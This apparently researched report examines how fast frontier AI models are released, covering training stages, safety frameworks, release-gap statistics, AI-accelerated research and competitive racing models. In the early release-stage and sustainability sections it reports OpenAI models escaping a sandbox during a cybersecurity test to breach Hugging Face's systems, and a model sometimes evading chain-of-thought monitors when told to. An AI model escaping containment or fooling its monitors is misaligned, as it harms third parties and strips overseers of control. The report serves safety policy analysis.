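# The pace of frontier AI model releases: what drives it and what a more sustainable approach would require

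## What does a more sustainable approach to releasing frontier models mean?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability for its time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are among the companies that build these models. The pace of their releases, usually measured by the number of days between new models, became a public issue in 2026, when the heads of both companies called for a slowdown. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has also called for a slowdown, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

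It is less obvious what should slow down, because the release date is the last in a series of decisions and a developer can delay any of them.

### From pretraining to general release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful case to follow because the company published a good deal about the delays before its release.

Training has two main parts. In pretraining, the first and largest, a model learns from a very large body of data. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. A developer's earliest chance to wait is before pretraining, when it decides the size of the run and which data to use. These choices already affect safety. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes part of Astra's improved alignment (how reliably a model acts as people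 intend) to the make-up of its pretraining data.

Developers have more opportunities to pause during RL, and more reason to, because models at this stage may run code and use software tools. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It delayed its largest planned RL run, meant for later versions of Astra, until 28 August. Pauses can also be much shorter. When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

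In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured documentation of why any frontier RL run is safe before continuing it. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI draws on the example of aviation and nuclear power, but concedes that matching their rigour will be hard.

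Developers test a model while training it and use a safety framework, a published set of rules on which capabilities require which safeguards, to decide how to act on the results. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI can't release a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the higher "Critical" threshold, it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra was. Astra scored 100% on an existing test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data. So it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, as it recounted in *Path to Astra* (2026). While taking that test, the model found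 and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

The next stage is internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats it as a separate stage between research and external deployment. Employees stop using the model inside a sealed environment and start using it for their ordinary work. It can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI put Astra through an alignment evaluation that could block its internal deployment. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

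A developer may then offer a limited preview, a release to a small group of approved users before, or instead of, a general release. A general release makes a model available to any customer or member of the public who meets ordinary terms. OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, at the US government's request, and moved to general release on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). OpenAI released Astra to the public but at first limited access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

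At this point a developer can also still decide not to release a finished model. In late September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont reported that OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Even after release, a developer can restrict or switch off a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't do this with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

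Other developers' policies include stages similar to OpenAI's. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared developers' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared features it lists include conditions for halting development and timetables for evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. But OpenAI itself makes the decision at each of these points. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result.

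### Where the phrase comes from

"A more sustainable approach" is not a technical term and has no known author or official definition. The closest statement from a developer is in OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the post that announced the June preview. OpenAI wrote that government control over who gets a new model should not become "the long-term default", and that it wanted "a repeatable process for future model releases". The word "sustainable" comes from a reporter's paraphrase in Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, which said the company viewed the current approach as neither ideal nor sustainable.

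In June, the complaint was about who may use a new model and who decides, but by September it was about speed. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), writing as OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that confidence in safety must increasingly "set the pace of AI progress". The proposals at Anthropic and OpenAI were now called pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast model capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Amodei said explicitly that this does not mean halting training.

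These requests are quite different. A fast, predictable government procedure would have addressed OpenAI's complaint in June without requiring models to improve more slowly.

### What might be unsustainable

At least three parts of the 2026 pattern could be hard to sustain: the work of safety review, the amount of computing power and money used, and the practice of negotiating each release with the government.

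Safety review gets harder as models get better. OpenAI spent several weeks attacking GPT-5.6's safeguards, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100, a common AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards across many different requests. Ten weeks after GPT-5.6's preview, OpenAI released Astra, with new safeguards that needed new attacks to test them. Some of the reviewers' tools were also becoming less effective. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting, and it found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what appears there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Two models from one company are not enough to show how fast the burden is growing, but it is hard to see how a fixed number of weeks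 per model could stay sufficient.

Running a trained model, known as inference, uses computing power, and so does checking its output. OpenAI said its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors, or about one extra chip for every five. That is not 20% of everything the company runs, and the figure varies a lot between workloads. A developer short of chips has to take the capacity for monitoring from other work. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from rebuilding its research environments.

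More staff or more chips won't fix the problem of case-by-case bargaining. Axios reported that OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month and still did not expect the government to approve each customer individually. Without a settled procedure, a developer can finish its own review on time and still not know when it may release the model.

Fixing one of these problems can do little for the others. Longer gaps between releases would give reviewers more time, but monitoring each model in use would cost just as much. There would be fewer negotiations with the government, but each would be just as unpredictable.

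### The pace of releases and the pace of capability

The speed at which models reach the public can slow without slowing the speed at which they become more capable, and vice versa. The two are easy to confuse because for years a new release usually meant a stronger model.

Slowing frontier development doesn't have to mean stopping releases, because a company can make its products cheaper without pushing the limit of what AI can do. OpenAI disclosed in August that it had paused part of its RL training, but wrote in its policy newsletter that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Astra came out about two weeks later. In *פחות משבועיים אחרי שקראו להאט*, an article for the Israeli news site ynet, קאהאן (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models less than two weeks after calling for a slowdown. This may be hypocritical, but it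 isn't a contradiction in itself, since the main promise of the new models was a much lower cost. OpenAI's mid-range GPT-5.6 model, Terra, was roughly as capable as the earlier GPT-5.5 at half the price, so counting its release as another step forward would overstate how fast capabilities were advancing.

The reverse case, in which a developer stops releasing models but keeps building stronger ones for its own staff to use, is more worrying. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, 日本時事新聞 reported, so a slower release schedule would not have prevented the break-in. Research can also involve larger set-ups than customers normally get. OpenAI gave the example of 10,000 AI agents working together on a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow.

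Even if a company does not release a model, using it internally can speed up the development of its successor. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Amodei wrote that this is starting to happen across the industry. Lehane said that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening, but that AI already speeds up parts of the research behind the next generation.

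Which pace matters more depends on the danger. The release date matters a great deal if the worry is that criminals will use a model to attack hospitals or banks, because they can't use an unreleased model unless they steal it. It matters much less if the worry is that developers will lose control of their own systems. Slowing only releases also has a political drawback, because the public, and any government that relies on public information, would know less and less about what the companies have.

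### Five tests

No law or company policy sets a standard for sustainable release, so this report compares the options using five tests of its own, based on the strains described above. People who weigh those strains differently might choose other tests.

1. *Developers finish the review before they expose people to the model.* "People" has to include employees and outsiders such as Hugging Face as well as customers, so the test applies to training and internal deployment too. No review is ever complete, and OpenAI kept outside experts attacking GPT-5.6 during its preview. The sensible demand is that the review fits the exposure: enough for twenty companies before twenty companies get access, and a good deal more before everyone does.

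2. *The developer can afford it.* This covers computing power, staff and lost sales. A safeguard that takes a fifth more compute is affordable only if the company will still pay for it in a quarter when chips are short and a rival has just released something better.

3. *Outsiders can check it.* Most of what the public knows about the delays to Astra comes from OpenAI. One answer is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor working inside a developer with access like an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to this and compared it to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In November OpenAI announced a pilot with four outside organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

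4. *It survives rivals who do not follow.* A practice that works only while every competitor does the same is really a proposal for an agreement, and it's better to say so. Amodei's plan does: Anthropic can admit evaluators alone, but the later steps need coordination across the industry and then between governments. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, likewise describes pacing as a mix of collective action among developers and government intervention.

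5. *Users and defenders still get useful access.* Without this test, a developer could pass the first one by releasing nothing. The case is strongest in cybersecurity, where the same skill finds a flaw for the person who will fix it and for the person who will exploit it. If similar capabilities are going to spread anyway, as Lehane expects, then each month in which defenders go without them is a month lost. How much weight this deserves depends on how long the spread takes, and on whether a developer can really tell defenders from attackers when it decides whom to let in.

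## How often are frontier models released, and is the pace rising?

Counting every launch, OpenAI and Anthropic released models more often in 2026 than in 2025, typically every three to five weeks. New generations, such as GPT-5 and GPT-6, come about a year apart, and it isn't clear that Anthropic is releasing them any faster.

### Counting every launch

The research group Epoch AI publishes release dates and capability scores for many AI models. The table below lists every date in Epoch's data on which OpenAI, Anthropic or Google launched at least one model that was not open-weight. The data ends at 13 August 2026, so the table does not include later launches such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

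| Developer | 2025 | 2026, to 13 August |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3-mini (31 Jan), GPT-4.5 (27 Feb), GPT-4.1 (14 Apr), o3 and o4-mini (16 Apr), o3-pro (10 Jun), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5 Pro (7 Oct), GPT-5.1 (13 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | GPT-5.3 Codex (5 Feb), GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano (17 Mar), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr), GPT-5.5 Instant (5 May), GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (9 Jul) |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Haiku 4.5 (15 Oct), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Sonnet 4.6 (17 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun), Sonnet 5 (30 Jun), Opus 5 (24 Jul) |
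| Google (Gemini) | 2.0 Flash Thinking (21 Jan), 2.0 Pro and Flash (5 Feb), 2.5 Pro (31 Mar, reissued 6 May and 5 Jun), 2.5 Flash (17 Apr, reissued 20 May, 17 Jun and 25 Sep), 3 Pro (18 Nov), 3 Flash (17 Dec) | 3.1 Pro (19 Feb), 3.1 Flash-Lite (3 Mar), 3.5 Flash (19 May), 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite (21 Jul), 3.7 Flash (13 Aug) |

The next table converts these dates into gaps between launches, counting each gap in the year of the later launch. The median is the middle gap when the gaps are sorted by size. OpenAI's eight gaps in 2025 were 2, 27, 28, 37, 46, 55, 58 and 61 days, so its median is 41.5 days, halfway between the middle two.

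| Developer and year | Gaps in days, in date order | Median |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2025 | 27, 46, 2, 55, 58, 61, 37, 28 | 41.5 |
| OpenAI 2026 | 56, 28, 12, 37, 12, 65 | 32.5 |
| Anthropic 2025 | 87, 75, 55, 16, 40 | 55 |
| Anthropic 2026 | 73, 12, 58, 42, 12, 21, 24 | 24 |
| Google 2025 | 15, 54, 17, 19, 14, 16, 12, 100, 54, 29 | 18 |
| Google 2026 | 64, 12, 77, 63, 23 | 63 |

Anthropic's median gap between releases more than halved and OpenAI's fell by about a fifth, while Google's more than tripled. Google's 2025 figure is low largely because it kept reissuing Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash under the same names, so I wouldn't conclude that it slowed down that much. The samples are also tiny. Adding just the 56-day gap between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra raises OpenAI's 2026 median to 37 days and halves its apparent speed-up.

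### Counting only new generations

A stricter rule counts only the first main model of each whole-number generation, leaving out point releases (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6) and cheaper variants (Mini, Flash, Haiku). So few launches qualify that comparing the gaps between them requires going back to 2023.

| Developer | Launches counted | Gaps in days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (14 Mar 2023), GPT-5 (7 Aug 2025), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep 2026) | 877, 392 |
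| Anthropic | Claude 2 (11 Jul 2023), Claude 3 Opus (29 Feb 2024), Claude Opus 4 (22 May 2025), Claude Fable 5 (9 Jun 2026) | 233, 448, 383 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro (13 Dec 2023), 2.0 Pro (5 Feb 2025), 3 Pro (18 Nov 2025) | 420, 286 |

Each developer has only two or three gaps between generations, too few to calculate a median for each year, but counting only generations completely changes the ranking. When every launch counted, Anthropic sped up most and Google seemed to slow down. When only generations count, Anthropic took longer over its last two than over the one before them, and Google seems to have sped up. This method still requires a judgement call, because OpenAI numbered its "o" models separately. Counting o3 as a generation would split the 877-day wait for GPT-5 into gaps of 764 and 113 days.

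### Published counts

Differences between these rules help explain why published counts vary. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested a remark by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. Mollick had suggested that if AI was helping to improve AI, the developers benefiting from it should release models faster, and that only Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be doing so. SwiftAlerts counted major releases from early 2023 to June 2026. In the latest four quarters, Anthropic made six, OpenAI five, Google four, DeepSeek two and Meta none. Over the whole period, Anthropic's rate roughly tripled and OpenAI's more than doubled, while the other three developers showed no sustained acceleration.

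SwiftAlerts' result for Anthropic and OpenAI matches the earlier count of all launches, but I put little weight on the details. SwiftAlerts says it excludes point releases, yet it counts GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Excluding all point releases would remove most of Anthropic's acceleration. SwiftAlerts also describes Google as sprinting in the second quarter of 2026, when Epoch's data contain only one Gemini launch. Its count of zero for Meta is correct only if Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, isn't a frontier model.

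Other counts pool many developers, which makes the gaps between releases much shorter. Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, counted flagship releases from seven developers and found an average gap of 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* uses a tracker that lists 223 releases from ten developers. These figures are useful to someone who has to keep up with the whole field, such as a government evaluator, but they are much less informative about any one company, because a pooled gap shrinks whenever another developer starts releasing models. Segreto counted 24 releases in 2025, an average of between three and four per developer, or about one every 15 weeks.

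### Why more launches need not mean more progress

Developers choose their models' version numbers, and equal steps in those numbers can accompany different changes in measured capability. GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch's capability index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. GPT-5.1 scores 149.6, and GPT-5.2, released four weeks after GPT-5.1, scores 153.3.

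Google's 2025 releases are a more extreme case. After the first Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, Google launched six more times by the end of September, and its best score rose by 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error. Gemini 3 Pro then added 7.2 points. Launch frequency would have wrongly suggested that Google was progressing quickly in the spring and stalling in the autumn. Launch timing can also depend on what rivals are doing. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both released models on 5 February 2026.

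A better measure counts only the launches that beat every earlier model from any developer. In Epoch's data, the median gap between these launches hardly changed, from 55 days in 2025 to 48 days in 2026 up to June. No model released between then and mid-August beat Claude Fable 5. Keenable cites a measure that varies far more. It fell from 147 days between records at the end of 2024 to 16 days a year later, then rose to 28 days by July 2026.

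The best score shows a similar pattern. Epoch found that it has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year before that. The change came with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. So the public frontier was advancing more than twice as fast in 2026 as in 2023, but its pace had been steady for almost two years.

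### Is AI-assisted research shortening the cycle?

If AI is now speeding up AI research, the past pace of releases may be a poor guide to the future pace. The most detailed outside evidence is about Anthropic. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the scores included those of unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

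METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

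METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, AI is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

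Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose where they relied on redacted material. METR added that much of that material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

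The part that METR did publish also has a serious rival explanation. On LessWrong, nostalgebraist (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024) points out that OpenAI's models had a similar speed-up in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. Each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, and perhaps Anthropic was later to benefit from training its models to reason. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and favours a mixture of a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and a moderate acceleration afterwards from using them internally.

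People also disagree about whether the speed-up is visible in released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, but that internal models rule this out. nostalgebraist thinks public scores are enough to show the change in slope. A rough calculation from Epoch's scores supports this second view. Between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best score rose by 20.4 points in 578 days, or 12.9 points a year. It then rose by 15.6 points in the 253 days to Claude Fable 5, or 22.4 points a year, which is 1.7 times as fast. If the second period is extended to July, when Claude Opus 5 launched without beating Fable 5, the ratio drops to 1.5. None of this can separate the effect of AI assistance from that of late-arriving reasoning training.

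The estimate also matters for Anthropic's safety framework, which has a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, also read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had passed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

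OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, covers the work that goes into a model. It estimates how often AI agents complete, without human intervention, the research tasks that staff give them. According to The Rundown AI's summary, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. But the mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

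Success also varied with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. Their weakness at inference code could matter for launches, since developers need that code to serve models to customers. Researchers told OpenAI that agents still had poor research judgement. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

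An earlier post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), is more cautious about what such numbers mean. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Researchers ran more experiments than ever in August, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025. OpenAI expected overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, because work that agents can't do becomes the bottleneck.

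Neither METR nor OpenAI measured the time between releases. METR's estimate is in benchmark points per year, and models can improve faster without being released more often. OpenAI's estimate covers individual tasks, and saving four hours on a task brings a launch forward only if that task was holding it up. Safety testing or a shortage of chips may still delay a launch as much as before. People at the company also still make the decision to release, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

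## How does competition push developers to release sooner?

A developer that holds back a model risks losing customers to a rival that doesn't. This is the best-documented commercial pressure on release dates. In 2026, people and businesses readily switched AI suppliers, and more of them switched around new launches. Investors, recruitment and rivalry with China can also push developers to hurry, but there is much less evidence that any of these has brought a particular release forward.

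### Customers who can switch

*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses credit and debit card records covering 174 million consumers up to April 2026. The major AI providers kept 20% to 45% of their paying customers from one year to the next, a lower share than many other subscription products keep. Switching rose around major model releases. Customers were very sensitive to price and cared much more about having an AI service than about which company provided it.

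The study leaves out businesses and free users, and only 2.9% of US consumers paid for one of these services in April. But consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026, compared with roughly 20% of Anthropic's.

Another data set suggests that customers are more loyal. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed people paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of those who paid only for ChatGPT were still subscribed, compared with 72.5% of those who also paid for Claude. If the 80.4% rate held for another six months, about 65% would remain after a year, well above the range in the card data. YipitData may miss some cancellations, which would explain part of the gap with the card data.

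Business customers can move faster, because many of them already pay several suppliers. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), Kharazian, lead economist at the corporate spending company Ramp, reports that 44.8% of Ramp's business customers paid Anthropic in October, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for any AI at all, so at least 28.6% paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. Switching is also becoming automatic. According to PYMNTS's *Stripe and Ramp Are Betting on AI Traffic Controllers* (2026), Stripe and Ramp were betting in August that businesses would send each task to whichever model did it best.

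Market shares have shifted quickly. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's share of business spending on direct access to models rose from 40% to 55% in a year, while OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31% and Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its figures deserve some caution. In Ramp's data, 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and most of them are venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. These customers are probably the best able to try a new model in its first week.

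Releasing often isn't enough to keep customers who switch easily, though, because they can still leave if a rushed model disappoints them and a competitor's is better. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considered weak by the company's standards. He blamed this partly on models that had fallen behind in practice, saying that people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 but were impressed by GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had released the three Claude models in just over three months.

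### Cheaper rivals and the launches of 22 September

Price competition gives developers another reason to launch sooner. Kharazian found that the average price of a million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, fell by 21% in a single month, so a developer that waits launches into a market with lower prices. Demand for the most expensive models is also limited. Landymore (2026), in *Nobody Wants Anthropic's Best AI Model Anymore*, cites Ramp data from 70,000 US companies, in which Claude Fable 5 had levelled off at 11% of spending on Anthropic's tools. Businesses were saving it for their hardest tasks and using cheaper models, including Chinese open-weight ones, for the rest.

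Open-weight models haven't taken much revenue from the leading developers so far. Menlo estimates that these models' share of business usage rose from 11% to 19% in a year, but they still account for only 4% of spending. Their main effect seems to be on the prices other developers can charge. 吕 (2026), in *最高降50%，OpenAI、Anthropic同日降价推新模型*, writes that Chinese models had been winning market share by offering better value, which forced American developers to compete on value as well.

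On 22 September 2026, ten days after Amodei called for a slowdown, OpenAI and Anthropic both launched cheaper models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at half the promotional price of their GPT-5.6 equivalents. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which it said cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. 吕 reports that OpenAI went first and Anthropic followed about an hour and a half later, but *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters* (Riley, 2026) reports that Anthropic went first.

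The order of the announcements doesn't matter much. Nobody can train and test a model in 90 minutes, so both companies must have had their models ready. Rivalry may have moved the announcements by hours or days, and it very likely affected the prices, but the timing is not evidence that either company cut its testing short. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 had been through its most rigorous alignment testing yet and that outside groups had evaluated it.

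Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, says that these were not frontier models, in the sense that they were not a major step up in capability. That description fits GPT-6 Sol better than Opus 5.5. One developer criticised GPT-6 Sol for scoring below GPT-5.6 Sol on a coding test, though OpenAI replied that the newer model was better overall. According to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5*, Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5.1, a flagship only a few weeks old, on important tests of how well models work as agents. Anthropic also gave it the same tier of cybersecurity and biology safeguards as Fable 5.1. A cheap model can therefore give many more people near-frontier capabilities, and it needs a correspondingly thorough review.

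### Investors, recruits and China

Anthropic applied to list its shares on the Nasdaq in October 2026. In June, Fortune (2026) had already described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing each other to go public. New shareholders will have little direct say over release dates. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status could lead some investors to value the shares at a discount.

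Anthropic faces financial pressure regardless of votes. Mowshowitz calculates that the company has $131 billion on hand and has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. It can easily afford to delay one model, but it can't honour those commitments unless sales keep growing. In his reading of the filing, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, and that it won't limit its pace alone. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to commercial ambition: "He is not worried enough to delay going public."

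The evidence on recruitment is mostly about pay. Karpf mentions entry-level jobs at Anthropic advertised at around $400,000 a year, and eight- or nine-figure offers from its competitors to top engineers, but these figures don't show that a developer released a model early to hire or keep staff. It's plausible that people with such offers prefer to work wherever the best models are, and that a developer that seems to have fallen behind will struggle to keep them.

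Competition with China is a reason to keep developing AI models but a poor reason to release them sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that such a race is profitable for Anthropic and makes war more likely. Even if Amodei is right, a country wouldn't lose its technical lead because a company released a finished model a month later, unless the lost sales slowed work on the next one.

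### A game with two developers

A simple game shows how two developers can both release early even though both would rather wait. Suppose A and B each have a finished model and must decide whether to release it now or test it longer, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs are illustrative, with A's first in each pair.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 10, 10 | 5, 13 |
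| A releases | 13, 5 | 7, 7 |

If B waits, A gets 13 by releasing and 10 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 7 by releasing and 5 by waiting. Releasing is better for A in both cases, so in game theory terms it dominates waiting. The same is true for B, so both release and get 7 each, when they would have gotten 10 each if both had waited.

Now suppose that releasing early carries an expected private loss, L, from things like lawsuits, an emergency withdrawal or lost trust. L is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, so a 10% chance of losing 25 makes L equal to 2.5. Releasing alone now yields 13 − L, and releasing together yields 7 − L each.

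- If L is below 2, releasing still dominates.
- If L is above 3, waiting dominates.
- If L is between 2 and 3, each developer does best by doing the opposite of the other. With L at 2.5, releasing alone pays 10.5, which beats 10, but joining a rival that has released pays 4.5, which is worse than 5.

In the middle range, each developer wants to be the only one that releases. If neither can tell what the other will do, the equilibrium is for each to release with probability 3 − L. When L is 2.5, each releases half the time, so both release together in a quarter of cases. Below that range, penalties don't change either developer's choice in this game. Raising L from 0 to 1.9 only makes early release less profitable.

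The game's most serious omission is harm to other people. Suppose an early release does 20 units of expected damage to the public, and the developer ends up paying for one of them. L is then 1, and both developers still release. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warns investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company can't lose more than it is worth, so no system of fines or damages could make it bear the full cost of such a disaster. The payoffs also leave out benefits to others, which count in favour of releasing earlier. For example, a hospital might use a new model to find its own security flaws.

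The game is also played only once, whereas real developers launch new models every few weeks. Suppose each developer waits until the other releases early, and then releases early in every later round. With L at zero, the first developer to release early gains 3 in that round and loses 3 in every later one. Waiting is then worthwhile if each round matters at least half as much as the one before it. For this to work, each developer must be able to see whether the other waited, which is easy with public launches and hard with internal deployment. Antitrust law may also limit what competitors can agree to.

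### What formal models of AI races add

*Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that first circulated in 2013, presents the best-known formal model. Several teams race to build a single transformative AI system. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and more safety means slower progress. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the losers get 1 minus their "enmity", a measure of how much they mind another team winning.

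Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. The leader can set its safety no higher than 0.4 without giving the second team a reason to undercut it, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, and winning that way would be worth just under 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth half of 0.4, or 0.2, so the second team gains nothing by undercutting. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity fell to 0.2, the same lead would be enough for full safety.

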